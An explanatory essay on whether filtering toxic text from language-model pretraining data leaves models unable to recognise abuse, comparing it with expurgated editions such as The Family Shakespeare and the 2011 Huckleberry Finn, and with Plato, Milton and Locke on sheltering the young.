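# Does filtering toxic text from training data leave language models naive? Expurgated books and sheltered childhoods as comparisons

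## The question, and how toxic text is filtered from training data

Large language models learn to write from a corpus, a very large collection of existing text. Most of it comes from the web, so it includes toxic text, meaning text that is abusive, threatening, obscene or hateful. Many developers therefore run a toxicity filter, a word list or automatic classifier that picks out toxic text so that they can delete it before training starts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, do some basic filtering for safety. The research group EleutherAI complained in *Deep Ignorance* that some developers report filtering but none describe how they do it.

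Developers filter toxic text in the hope that a model trained without abuse should be less likely to produce it. But such a model may also fail to recognise abuse. It might answer a hateful question as though it were an ordinary one, or let through a post that it was supposed to catch. Rathi and Radford raise this concern about refusal, arguing that a model may need to have learned about undesirable material to respond to it properly. Parents and editors had the same argument long before language models existed. A child or reader who has never encountered bad material may be good, or may only be naive, meaning that they do no harm but can't recognise it either.

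### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The developer splits the corpus into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The judge sentenced him to three years in", for example, it might give "prison" a probability of 0.6. If the next token is "prison", the penalty is −log 0.6, or about 0.5. If the model had given "prison" only 0.01, the penalty would have been about 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. Over the whole corpus, training reduces the sum of −log p(next token | tokens before it).

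That sum doesn't distinguish good documents from bad ones. An abusive forum thread contributes terms just as an encyclopedia article does, and the model lowers its penalty on the thread by giving high probability to the abusive reply that comes next. If the developer deletes the thread, its terms disappear, and the model loses some of its tendency to continue abuse along with some of its familiarity with the words, tones and settings in which abuse comes. People disagree about filtering because the same examples supply both.

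A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Given the first half of an abusive thread, it tends to write more abuse.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers train the base model on example answers, or on pairs of answers with the one people prefer marked. According to Rathi and Radford, pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training draws them out in a form people can use. If that is right, a gap left by pretraining could matter a good deal later, because post-training builds on existing abilities. But the same account also gives a strong reason to filter. They argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has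 it, and users keep finding ways round the refusals that post-training adds.

### How a filter decides

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists the usual methods. A developer can block whole web domains, block documents that contain certain words (as the makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, did), or run a classifier to detect toxic text. A fourth method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A model trained on harmful text predicts similar text unusually well, so low perplexity under that model suggests that a text is harmful.

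To filter with a classifier, a developer scores each document from 0 to 1, removes every document above a chosen threshold, and pretrains a model from scratch on the rest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) followed these steps in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. Without some such precaution, a filtered model differs from its comparison in the total amount of text it trained on, as well as in the amount of harmful text.

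A lower toxicity threshold makes the filter stricter. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

Their scores came from Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and trained on comments from online forums. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The tool gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit text, though researchers mostly use the general toxicity score. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) report that Perspective API's documentation suggests thresholds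 from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. They also warn that by "toxic" they mean only that a document triggered the classifier, whatever a human reader would think of it, a caveat that applies to most research on filtering.

Welbl and colleagues explain that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier has more confidence that the text is toxic, not that the text is worse. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a veiled death threat.

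Researchers disagree about how literally to take the scores. Welbl and colleagues call them calibrated, intended to reflect the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call them uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not, a balance no real corpus has. Suppose that a score of 0.7 does mean a 70% chance of toxicity in the half-and-half set. The score is then evidence of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, in favour of toxicity. If only one document in a hundred in the actual corpus is toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 2.3 to 99, so a document scoring 0.7 would have roughly a 2% chance of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument when it comes to filtering a web corpus, and a threshold is safer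 to treat as an adjustable cutoff than as a probability.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so a threshold of 0.5 may remove different documents in different years. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### One slur in three documents

Suppose "drusk" is an insult for people from a certain island. It appears in an abusive post aimed at an islander, in a novel whose villain uses it, and once, as a quotation, in a newspaper report on a harassment trial. The scores below are invented.

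| Document | Score | Word list containing "drusk" | Strict threshold (0.3) | Loose threshold (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive post | 0.94 | removed | removed | removed |
| Novel | 0.62 | removed | removed | kept |
| Court report | 0.25 | removed | kept | kept |

The word list leaves no uses of "drusk" in the training data. The strict threshold leaves the word only in the court report, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 would remove that too. The loose threshold leaves it in both the novel and the court report, where the surrounding text shows what kind of word it is and what it does to people. The settings therefore differ both in how much they remove and in the contexts in which the word remains. None of them removes a fourth document, a courteous letter to the editor proposing that islanders be barred from renting flats, if the letter avoids the word and scores 0.1.

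Developers must also choose how to score long texts. Perspective API reads only the first 501 characters of whatever it receives, Hartmann and colleagues note, so a developer who submits a whole novel gets a score for about the first half-page. When Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, they cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and took the highest score. That method catches a villain's toxic lines in chapter twelve, but it also makes long documents more likely to be removed, since one toxic piece is enough.

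Mendu and colleagues would sort the three documents differently. They object to dividing text into only safe and toxic, because that lumps together people who promote harm and people who discuss it. They add a middle class, "topical", for news reports, medical advice and scholarship. The court report belongs there, and a developer could choose to keep it. But topical pages are hard to identify, and the researchers' own classifier tends to make its errors on pages that merely report someone else's abuse.

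### Three things to measure

"Does filtering work?" has at least three answers, because a model can do well by one measure and badly by another.

Toxic generation is how much toxic text a model produces. A common test uses RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings of English web text. The model writes 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective API scores them for toxicity. Welbl and colleagues report two figures from this test. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, across openings, of the highest of the 25 scores. Probability of toxicity is the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. If a model's highest scores on two openings are 0.2 and 0.8, both figures are 0.5. Both depend on the worst continuation of each opening, so a model that produces one toxic continuation in 25 can score as badly as one that produces a toxic continuation every time.

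Hartmann and colleagues stress a problem with using the same classifier both to filter the corpus and to grade the model. If the classifier misses veiled hatred, the filter leaves it in the corpus, the model can learn it, and the classifier misses it again when grading the model's output.

Toxicity recognition is how well a model can tell toxic text from harmless text. It matters most for models that moderate other people's posts. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes the aim for such models as identifying toxic content without learning to produce it. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakens recognition. They tested it by training each pretrained model further on labelled examples, then scoring it on examples it had not seen. Since every model gets the same further training, systematic differences in the results must come from pretraining.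 The further training also teaches the model something about toxicity, so the test measures how well pretraining prepared the model to learn the distinction, rather than what it already knew. A linear probe doesn't require retraining the model. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity to see whether they can detect a concept there.

Correctability is how much a developer can reduce a model's bad behaviour after pretraining, and how much the model's other abilities suffer as a result. The developer can use prompting (instructions in the text that the model receives), steering (shifting the model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it writes) and post-training. Other abilities have to be measured too, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* makes the surprising argument that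 pretraining on more toxic data can improve correctability by making a model's toxicity easier to control later.

The invented slur shows how a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. A model pretrained on text filtered with the word list will hardly ever write "drusk", so it does very well on toxic generation. But when used as a moderator, it fails to recognize the slur in a notice reading "No drusks in this building" and approves it, perhaps on the assumption that a drusk is a kind of pet. Correcting the model might take one line of explanation in the prompt, or it might take thousands of examples. A model pretrained on the whole corpus could show the reverse pattern, flagging the notice at once but writing the word itself whenever a user sets up a context for it.

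### The comparison with books and children

In this comparison, the training corpus corresponds to the book, or to everything a child hears and reads. The filter corresponds to the editor who cuts or alters indecent or harmful passages to make an expurgated edition, and the developer to the parent who decides what to keep out of reach. Even these matches are loose, because an editor removes lines from a play and keeps the rest, while a filter that works on whole documents removes the entire play. The comparison is still a good source of hypotheses, for example that a sheltered learner will behave well until it meets something new, or that including bad material with a warning works better than leaving it out. It is not evidence for these hypotheses, because how a child turned out cannot settle what a program will do after training to predict tokens.

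In a blog post, *Filtering vs finetuning*, J. Wu (2021) compares filtering training data to sheltering a child, and calls this "a very imperfect analogy". Wu argues that someone who wants to raise an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, rather than shelter the child from it. Wu, whose job included work on fine-tuning (a form of post-training), would likewise keep racist documents in the corpus so that the model learns what racism is, and then train it to argue back. Wu concedes that this is harder than filtering. It requires good training examples, probably with people involved in making them, and it forces the developer to decide what the model should do when someone asks for a racist essay, a decision that Wu says filtering avoids.

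Wu also predicts that filtering will work less well as models improve, because a capable model will infer the intent behind a racist essay even if it has never read one like it. But a model that can do that should also be able to recognise the essay as racist, so the comparison with a sheltered child fits it poorly. The two objections seem to apply to different models. Filtering risks leaving a model naive if it generalises poorly, and may achieve little if it generalises well.

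## The Family Shakespeare and other expurgated editions

The verb "bowdlerize" comes from *The Family Shakespeare*, an edition of the plays that Henrietta Bowdler and her brother Thomas prepared for families to read aloud at home. It is the best-known expurgated edition in English. It is also unusually easy to study because the original survives. Anyone can compare the two texts to see what readers of the cut version missed, which isn't possible with a sheltered childhood.

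### The editors and their rule

Henrietta (Harriet) Bowdler published 20 of Shakespeare's plays at Bath in 1807, in four small volumes, cutting about a tenth of the text. In her preface, quoted in Golda Meir Library's *The Family Shakespeare*, she wrote that she had tried to remove whatever might give "just offence to the religious and virtuous mind". She wanted young readers to know Shakespeare's beauties without reading anything that might make them blush. Most of her cuts were sexual passages or references to Roman Catholicism, according to Senate House Library's *The Family Shakespeare*, though she also dropped scenes that she merely found dull. She added no notes, so nothing on the page showed where she had cut a passage.

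The 1807 edition appeared anonymously, probably because a woman could not publicly admit to understanding the jokes she had taken out. Thomas put his own name on the enlarged edition of 1818. EBSCO, a reference publisher, presumes that he wanted to protect his sister's reputation. Her role stayed hidden for nearly two centuries, and the Golda Meir Library still credits him with the 1807 volumes.

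Thomas's edition had 36 plays in ten volumes, everything except *Pericles*. On the title page he promised that "nothing is added to the original text" and that he had left out only what a family could not decently read. He and Harriet came from the same household and applied nearly the same rule to the same plays, but they often disagreed about what to cut. Noel Perrin compared their work in *Dr. Bowdler's Legacy* (1969), the standard history of expurgated books. According to Whiki's *Perrin 1969*, a set of online reading notes on that history, Thomas put back many of the dull passages and some of the improper ones, but cut hundreds that Harriet had left alone.

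Thomas imagined a father reading to his family on a winter's evening in the country. In a preface that Claremont Colleges Library quotes, he wrote that he wanted to save this father from "falling unawares among words and expressions" that would embarrass someone or force him to stop and look ahead. The Bowdlers' own father had read Shakespeare to them, skipping or changing lines so smoothly that they never suspected it. Molly Yarn, who has written about Shakespeare's women editors, describes the edition as an attempt to reproduce those readings in print.

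### Four altered passages

Stories about Bowdler are unreliable. The critic Michiko Kakutani and the columnist William Safire both accused him of changing Lady Macbeth's "Out, damned spot" to "Out, crimson spot", but that change comes from Thomas and Stephen Bulfinch's 1865 edition. The changes below are Bowdler's own. Sampson's altered line comes from Cambridge University Press's reissue of the 1853 *Romeo and Juliet*, and the original from the same publisher's annotated edition of the play. Mercutio's and Iago's lines come from Claremont Colleges Library's comparison of its 1843 copy of Bowdler with the second folio, a 1632 collection of Shakespeare's plays. The spelling here is modern.

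| Speaker | Shakespeare | Bowdler |
|---|---|---|
| Sampson, *Romeo and Juliet*, I.1 | "I will take the wall of any man or maid of Montague's" | "I will take the wall of any man of Montague's" |
| Mercutio, *Romeo and Juliet*, II.4 | "the bawdy hand of the dial is now upon the prick of noon" | "the hand of the dial is now upon the point of noon" |
| Iago, *Othello*, I.1 | "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs" | "your daughter and the Moor are now together" |
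| Aaron, *Titus Andronicus*, II.1 | "revel in Lavinia's treasury" | "revel with Lavinia" |

Sampson, a servant of the Capulets, is boasting about what he will do to the Montagues. To "take the wall" was to walk on the clean side of the street and force the other person towards the gutter. No list of bad words would catch "or maid", but Bowdler removed the words because they lead to Sampson's next speech, which he also cut. In it, Sampson says that he will push Montague's men from the wall and thrust the maids against it. This is the play's first hint that the feud threatens women as well as men, and without it the reader sees only men looking for a fight.

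Yet Bowdler kept the same servants' joking about whether they will "stand", which the annotated edition explains as both standing firm in a fight and having an erection. Perhaps he missed the second meaning, or trusted his readers to miss it. Either way, only readers who already knew that meaning would have understood the joke.

The change to Mercutio's line is a small breach of the promise on the title page, since "point" is Bowdler's word, not Shakespeare's. In the original, Mercutio is teasing Juliet's Nurse, and she is outraged. The altered line only gives the time, so she has no reason to be outraged by it.

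The change to Iago's speech matters more. Iago is shouting up at a senator's window at night to tell him that his daughter Desdemona has eloped with Othello, who is Black. Just before the changed line, in the original text at Project Gutenberg, he shouts that "an old black ram" is "tupping your white ewe", and Bowdler cut that line. His readers still learn that Desdemona and Othello are together and that her father is furious, but they can't see that Iago enraged him by describing the marriage as two animals mating and adding race to make it worse. The rest of the tragedy depends on Iago's talent for making other people picture what he describes, and this is the audience's first chance to recognise it.

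In *Titus Andronicus*, Aaron urges two brothers to rape Lavinia. Bowdler's wording, "Revel with Lavinia", could describe a party, but he left in other references to the rape, from which an attentive reader would work out what had happened. Readers can fill in a cut when enough of the surrounding story remains, so they missed less than a list of deleted lines suggests.

### Plays that could not be cut

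Bowdler admitted that he could not expurgate *Othello* satisfactorily. In his preface to the play, which appears in Cambridge University Press' *Othello* (2010), he called it one of the noblest works in any language but "unfortunately little suited to family reading". Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and evidence of adultery is inherently indecent. If an editor removes that evidence, Othello kills his wife for almost no reason and becomes a worse man than the one Shakespeare wrote. Bowdler believed that nobody would want to "aggravate the guilt of Othello" in this way.

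He also decided that he could not remove all of Othello's abusive language, because readers would then lose sight of the horror of jealousy and revenge. This is a better argument against expurgation than most of his critics made. He was saying that the language serves a moral purpose, since readers have to hear what jealousy sounds like to be appalled by it.

So he cut many of the minor characters' indecencies but, against his own principle, left much of the rest. He advised any family that still found the play improper to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet", meaning from the shared sitting room to a private study. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the literary scholar Adam Kitzes finds this ironic, because the purpose of the edition was to let people read Shakespeare aloud.

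Bowdler had a different problem with *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, who governs Vienna while the Duke is away, offers to spare a condemned man if the man's sister Isabella, a novice nun, will sleep with him. In the preface in Cambridge University Press' *Measure for Measure*, Bowdler complained mostly about the story. He objected that Angelo is atrociously wicked, defends himself without shame and is hardly punished at the end, and that another character hopes he will make a good husband because he has been "a little bad". Deleting words fixes none of this. Angelo can make his offer in polite verse, much as the courteous letter about barring islanders from flats got past every filter in the earlier example.

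Bowdler complained that he could hardly separate the play's indecent expressions, too, from its plot. In 1818 he gave up and printed a stage version by the actor John Philip Kemble, then supplied his own in the next edition. Kitzes (2013) argues in *The Hazards of Expurgation* that Bowdler's work on the play combined nostalgia for literature shared aloud among friends with an acceptance that Shakespeare now reached people as carefully edited print. A father reading aloud can drop a scene one evening and restore it when his children are older, whereas every family that buys a printed edition gets the same cuts.

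### Defenders and critics

The case for *The Family Shakespeare* depends on what its readers would have read without it. Francis Jeffrey reviewed it in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1821 and wrote that Shakespeare contained many passages a father could not read to his children or a brother to his sister. *Bowdlerized Shakespeare*, in First Things, quotes him on the "extreme awkwardness, and even distress" of noticing one too late.

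Reading Shakespeare aloud was a common entertainment at the time. Skinner (2011), in *A Critical and Historical Analysis of Charles and Mary Lamb's Tales from Shakespeare*, cites Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park*, in which Henry Crawford reads *Henry VIII* to the household and jumps from one good speech to the next. A reader that skilful could also skip indecent lines, and the Bowdlers removed them for families who had no such reader.

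Some of the Bowdlers' contemporaries objected to Shakespeare even in expurgated form. According to Whiki's notes, the reviewer for the *Christian Observer* was appalled that Harriet Bowdler had cut so little and thought that people should not read Shakespeare at all. Where parents felt like that, the alternative to the cut plays was no Shakespeare. The poet Algernon Charles Swinburne, whose own verse had scandalised Victorian reviewers, made this defence in 1894, writing that "No man ever did better service to Shakespeare" than the one who made it possible to give him to intelligent and imaginative children.

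Jeffrey had gone further than this defence requires, arguing that lines unfit for decent company could give little pleasure in private either, and that printers should stop printing them. If they did, a child who outgrew the family edition would have no full text to move on to, and nobody could check what the editor had taken out.

Critics attacked the edition for cutting too much and for cutting too little. The *Monthly Review* had welcomed Harriet's version, but in 1820 its reviewer said of Thomas that "the nicest person has the nastiest ideas", and complained that he had removed indelicacies the reviewer could not see. *Blackwood's Magazine* called the book a "piece of prudery in pasteboard". According to Skinner, the Reverend John Rogers Pitman objected in 1822 that Bowdler had altered the plays injudiciously and had still left in too much that was coarse and profane. Pitman was publishing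 his own school Shakespeare, so he had a reason to find fault. Both complaints can still be true of one edition, just as a classifier can remove harmless documents and miss harmful ones at the same threshold.

The more basic objection came from the writer Richard Whiteing, who in 1916 compared Bowdler to "a baby playing with a pair of shears". Whiteing thought children should learn to face the scandalous parts of Shakespeare rather than grow up protected from them, which is close to what John Milton had said about bad books in 1644. Index on Censorship, a magazine about free expression, similarly argues that the racism and antisemitism in *Othello* and *The Merchant of Venice* make modern audiences uncomfortable and so push them to ask harder questions. The magazine adds that schools have often taught a redacted Shakespeare. But both arguments hold against Swinburne only if the full plays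 would have reached the same children, with someone at hand to discuss them.

### Marking passages and setting them apart

The Bowdlers mostly used silent cutting, which removes a passage without leaving any sign that it was there. Mercutio's "point of noon" is an example of substitution, in which an editor replaces offending words with milder ones. A third method, setting apart, keeps the offending material but marks it or moves it elsewhere, so readers can tell what the editor thought of it.

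Francis Gentleman had already tried marking indecent lines in Bell's Shakespeare, an eighteenth-century edition based on theatre scripts. He printed them in italics as a signal to skip them, hoping to make the plays "more instructive and intelligible, especially to the ladies and to youth" (quoted from Perrin in Whiki's notes). Italics would have solved Bowdler's problem on the winter's evening, since a father reading aloud could see the indecent lines in advance and leave them out. They would have been less useful with a child reading alone, because they also showed the child where those lines were.

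Editors of the Bible tried both marking passages and moving them. In 1796 Beilby Porteus, the Bishop of London, published a Bible that graded the chapters. A starred 1 stood above the words of Christ, a plain 1 above other spiritual or practical chapters, and a 2 above historical ones, while the rest had no mark. Porteus's Bible sold well and had a society to promote it. In 1828 a Quaker printer, William Alexander, moved the chapters and verses he thought unsuitable for reading aloud into a separate "Private Perusal Series". He printed only 6 of a planned 20 parts. Buyers seem to have liked advice about what to skip more than a Bible with those passages separated out, though two books are weak evidence.

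The most famous example of moving obscene passages rather than cutting them is the Delphin edition of Martial, a Roman poet who wrote some 1,500 short satirical poems, many of them obscene. The Delphin classics were editions of ancient writers made for the education of Louis XIV's heir, the Dauphin. By most accounts, the editor of the Martial volume printed the obscene poems together at the back. Byron made fun of this arrangement in the first canto of *Don Juan*, published in 1819, the year after Thomas Bowdler's edition. Young Juan studies from a book whose learned editors, too fond of the poet to mutilate his work, have gathered the gross parts into an appendix, "Which saves, in fact, the trouble of an index". Byron added a note insisting that such an edition existed.

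Byron's joke is fair if the aim was to keep boys away from the poems. But the appendix works fairly well as a way of teaching them what respectable people thought obscene, because it contains only poems the editor judged obscene. It also does little damage to Martial, whose epigrams are separate poems that mostly make sense by themselves. An appendix of Iago's worst lines would be much less useful. A reader would learn that the lines were offensive, but would need the scene to understand what Iago wanted from them.

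Charles and Mary Lamb instead retold the plays as prose stories for children in *Tales from Shakespeare*, which came out in the same year as Harriet's edition. Skinner stresses that the Lambs wanted the stories to prepare children to read the plays, not to replace them. The child knew that the full plays existed and could expect to read them later.

### Replacing a slur in Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* satirizes the slaveholding society of the Mississippi valley before the Civil War. Huck, a white boy, tells the story in the language of the people around him and uses the n-word more than two hundred times. In 2011 the Alabama publisher NewSouth Books released an edition in which the Twain scholar Alan Gribben replaced the word with "slave". Developers can do something similar by having a machine rewrite toxic sentences in training data instead of deleting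 them.

Critics, including Kakutani, objected strongly, and many argued that the change would keep pupils from seeing the racism that Twain was attacking. One scene in the novel supports them. Huck invents a steamboat accident, and a kindly woman asks whether anyone was hurt. Huck says that nobody was, but that a Black man was killed, and she calls that lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. With "slave" in Huck's answer, a pupil can still see that neither of them counts the dead man as a person, but not that a friendly boy and a motherly woman could use the slur in passing, without anger.

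Replacing the slur with "slave" also turns a reference to race into a reference to legal status. Huck's drunken father rages because a Black professor from Ohio is free and can vote in his home state. A mechanical replacement would make the professor a "free slave".

Gribben replied that the alternative was often not to teach the book. Teachers had told him that they admired the novel but could no longer assign it because of the word. He had been saying "slave" when he read Twain aloud to classes and library audiences, and found that they preferred it. Bowdler's father had done much the same in his parlour without telling his listeners, but Gribben explained the change in his introduction. A pupil who reads the introduction knows that the original text contained a slur, and almost any American teenager knows which one.

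Gribben's defence depends on what pupils would have read without his edition. In a school that had already dropped the novel, the edition gave them most of a book they would otherwise have missed. Where a teacher would have assigned Twain's text and discussed the word in class, pupils lost something and gained little. Gribben relied mainly on what teachers told him, which shows that some schools had dropped the novel but not how many.

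### The effect on readers

No empirical study seems to have tested whether people who grew up on an expurgated Shakespeare behaved differently from people who grew up on the full one, or differed in what they could recognise. The same appears to be true of the NewSouth *Huckleberry Finn*. A teacher could easily test part of the question by giving one class Iago's speech as Shakespeare wrote it and another class Bowdler's version, then asking both why Desdemona's father is so angry.

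Sales figures show what parents and schools wanted to buy, but they don't measure how the children who read expurgated editions turned out. Senate House Library counts fifty editions of *The Family Shakespeare* by 1900, but Whiki's notes on Perrin give a total of 15,250 sets, fewer than 200 a year. The publisher also sold single plays to schools from 1864, and dozens of rival expurgated Shakespeares were on sale by the end of the century, so many more children must have read the plays in some cut form.

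Even a good comparison would have trouble separating the book's effect from the household's, because parents who bought *The Family Shakespeare* probably sheltered their children in other ways too. Those children could also learn about what the book left out from other sources. A farmer's daughter, for example, would have seen animals mate. An expurgated edition removes lines from only one book, whereas a toxicity filter screens nearly everything a model will read in pretraining.

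The clearest picture of a reader left naive by expurgation comes from fiction. In Matthew Lewis's novel *The Monk*, from the 1790s, Antonia knows the Bible well but is dangerously innocent. Her mother copied it out by hand for her and left out every coarse passage. The monk goes on to rape and kill her. Porteus was furious at the slur on Scripture and demanded that Lewis remove the passage from later editions, which he did. Antonia's fate doesn't prove anything about real readers, but it shows that people were worrying about what expurgation did to the innocent before Harriet Bowdler began cutting Shakespeare.

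The Bowdlers are the best-documented real case. They first heard Shakespeare with the indecent parts cut by their father, and they didn't know anything was missing. As adults they could easily recognize indecency, and Thomas found it where a professional reviewer saw none, but by then they had read the plays in full. Their father's cuts did them no lasting harm as readers, perhaps because they could still read the uncut plays.

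## Plato, Milton, Locke and Rousseau on keeping the young from vice

The Bowdlers heard a clean Shakespeare as children and read the full one as adults. More than two thousand years earlier, Plato's *Republic* had recommended much the same order for the rulers of an ideal city, who were to be kept away from vice while young and study it when old. John Milton attacked Plato's censorship by name in 1644, and John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau later proposed their own schedules for introducing the young to vice. All four relied on anecdote and on what they took to be common knowledge about the young, so their conclusions are closer to hypotheses than to findings. But their disagreements are useful, and people who argue about filtering today often repeat one of the four without his qualifications.

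### Plato on stories for children

In the *Republic*, a dialogue written in the fourth century BC, Socrates describes how to educate the guardians, the class that defends and governs the city. Their education starts with stories, because children hear stories before they are taught anything else. Socrates wants the city to approve or reject every story and to persuade nurses and mothers to tell only the approved ones.

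Plato's chief example is Hesiod's tale of the god Cronos, who attacked his father Uranus and later suffered at the hands of his own son. A young man who has heard it can tell himself, when he turns on his father, that he is only following the greatest of the gods. Plato would leave the story untold even if it were true. If some rite made it necessary, he would tell it only to a few people sworn to secrecy, who would first have to sacrifice an animal so large and rare that hardly anyone could get one.

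Plato assumes that children copy the gods and heroes they hear about, and that they can't tell an allegory from a plain statement, so a respectable hidden meaning doesn't protect them. He also assumes that opinions formed at that age tend to be permanent. His argument depends mostly on this last assumption, since a city could tolerate bad stories if their effects wore off by the age of twenty. Plato gives no evidence for it, and his own life suggests otherwise. Greek boys of his class grew up on Homer and Hesiod, but he came to reject what both poets said about the gods.

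Plato's censorship allows a story to include wrongdoing if the poet judges it correctly. A poet may show a god punishing wicked people, for example, provided he adds that they were wretched because they needed punishment and that they were better off for it.

Plato worried more about performance, because Greek pupils recited poetry aloud and in character, and he thought that imitation kept up from youth hardens into habit. He therefore says that guardians must never play cowards or drunks trading insults, though they must know about mad and bad people. Similarly, a developer may want a model to recognise abuse without writing any. Scholars disagree about how much poetry Plato bans. *The Myth of Er in Plato’s Republic* argues that he excludes only mimetic poetry, in which the speaker impersonates the characters, and relies on simple narrative to form a just soul.

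### The doctor and the judge

A little later Glaucon, Plato's brother, suggests that the best doctors will have treated the most patients, and that the best judges will likewise have mixed with all sorts of people. Socrates agrees only about doctors. He says a doctor would do well to have had every disease himself, because he treats bodies with his mind, and a sickly body need not harm the mind. But a judge governs souls with his own soul, and if he learned about crime by growing up among criminals and committing crimes himself, he has damaged that soul.

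Plato thinks a future judge must know nothing of wickedness while he is young. He admits that this makes decent people seem simple in their youth and leaves them "easily deceived by the wicked", because they have nothing in themselves that corresponds to what bad people feel. He therefore wants the judge to be an old man who learned about injustice late and has spent years studying it in other people.

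Plato's other candidate for judge is a clever rogue who has done many wrongs and suspects everyone. He does well among other rogues but looks stupid among honest people, because he distrusts them for no reason and can't recognise a sound character. He still passes for wise, because he meets more bad people than good. The innocent young judge would acquit too many guilty people, while the rogue would convict too many innocent ones, and a court in a rough town might take years to notice the rogue's mistakes.

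Plato's argument requires that a good man can learn about badness but a bad man can never learn about goodness, and it is hard to see why. If the rogue fails to recognize honesty because he has no pattern of it in himself, an honest man should fail to recognize fraud for the same reason. If education can give the honest man the pattern he lacks, perhaps it could do the same for the rogue. Paul Shorey, Plato's translator, quotes George Eliot in a note. In *Adam Bede*, she doubted that higher natures simply understand lower ones, and thought they had to learn this understanding through "a good deal of hard experience".

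Plato's partial answer is that knowing the virtues and knowing their opposites belong to one skill, like reading. Someone who has learned the alphabet well can recognize letters in small words and large ones, and even their reflections in water. Likewise, someone who knows courage thoroughly will notice cowardice. This seems right for a spelling mistake but less convincing for a confidence trick, which somebody has designed to look like honesty.

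Plato would keep bad stories from the young but also arrange temptations for them. Before any of the guardians may rule, the city exposes them to fears and then to pleasures, as a trainer leads colts towards a noise to see whether they shy. In the *Laws*, a later dialogue, an Athenian presses a Spartan and a Cretan on why their lawgivers made citizens endure pain so that they would learn to master it, but gave them no such practice with pleasure. Shorey mentions a half-serious proposal in the same work to hold supervised drinking parties as a safe test of character.

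### Milton on untested virtue

In June 1643 Parliament ordered that nobody print a book until an official had licensed it. Milton protested in *Areopagitica* in November 1644, according to Jebb's *Milton and Freedom of Speech* (1918). He wrote it as a speech to Parliament, and he makes two different claims in defence of reading bad books.

One of Milton's arguments is that, since Adam ate the apple, people have known good only through evil, and the two grow so closely together that they are hard to tell apart. Anyone who wants to choose well must therefore understand vice, including what makes it attractive. Everyone has to learn this somewhere, and a book is the least dangerous place, because a reader can study a seducer's whole speech and then put the book down. It is harder to walk away from a seducer in person.

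The other claim is that virtue has merit only if it has been tested. Milton "cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue" that has never faced vice, and he calls such innocence blank rather than pure. In his account, God gave Adam the freedom to choose and kept a temptation almost always before his eyes, because without the choice Adam would have been a puppet and deserved nothing for obeying. Milton argues that removing the occasions for sin removes just as much virtue, because both are made from the same material.

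Milton also thought that censorship would fail. He argued that taking away a miser's treasure does not cure his greed. Anyone who licensed books to improve morals would also have to license songs, guitars, clothes and conversation. Licensing books alone would be like shutting a park gate to keep the crows in. He thought Plato's rules for poets made sense only in an imaginary city that regulated everything else as well.

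Some of Milton's examples cause problems for his argument. He says that the theologian Arminius read an anonymous treatise in order to refute it and was persuaded by it. Milton uses the story to show that licensing is futile, since scholars pick up errors from books more easily than the ignorant do, and nobody can take away scholars' books without ending scholarship. But the story conflicts with his claim that books are the safe place to meet error. He also praises the poet Edmund Spenser for sending the knight Guyon through the cave of Mammon with his guide, a palmer, so that he might see vice and still abstain. In Spenser's poem, Guyon enters the cave without the palmer, resists everything he is offered, and faints when he returns to the open air.

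Milton wrote about what "every mature man" should be free to read. He says children and "childish men" lack the skill to handle dangerous books, and he would urge them to leave such books alone, although he doubts that any licenser could make them do so. Richard Whiteing went further than Milton, because he wanted children to face the scandalous parts of Shakespeare.

### Locke on the sheltered young man

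Locke wrote *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693) as advice on bringing up a gentleman's son with a private tutor. He had noticed that young men often ran wild as soon as they left a strict home, and he gives his explanation in section 94. The boy grows up with a false picture of the world. When he enters it and finds it different, new acquaintances tell him that the rules he learned were only for children and that grown men enjoy whatever they like. The fashionable people around him seem to confirm this. He wants to look like a man, so he breaks his tutor's rules and makes sure people see him do it.

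Plato's innocent can't recognize bad people. Locke's young man has that problem too, but he has also discovered that his teachers misled him about the world, so he stops believing what they told him about how to live in it. Learning to recognize vice wouldn't solve this second problem, because he could know exactly what a gaming house was and still walk in if he had decided that the warnings against it were meant for children.

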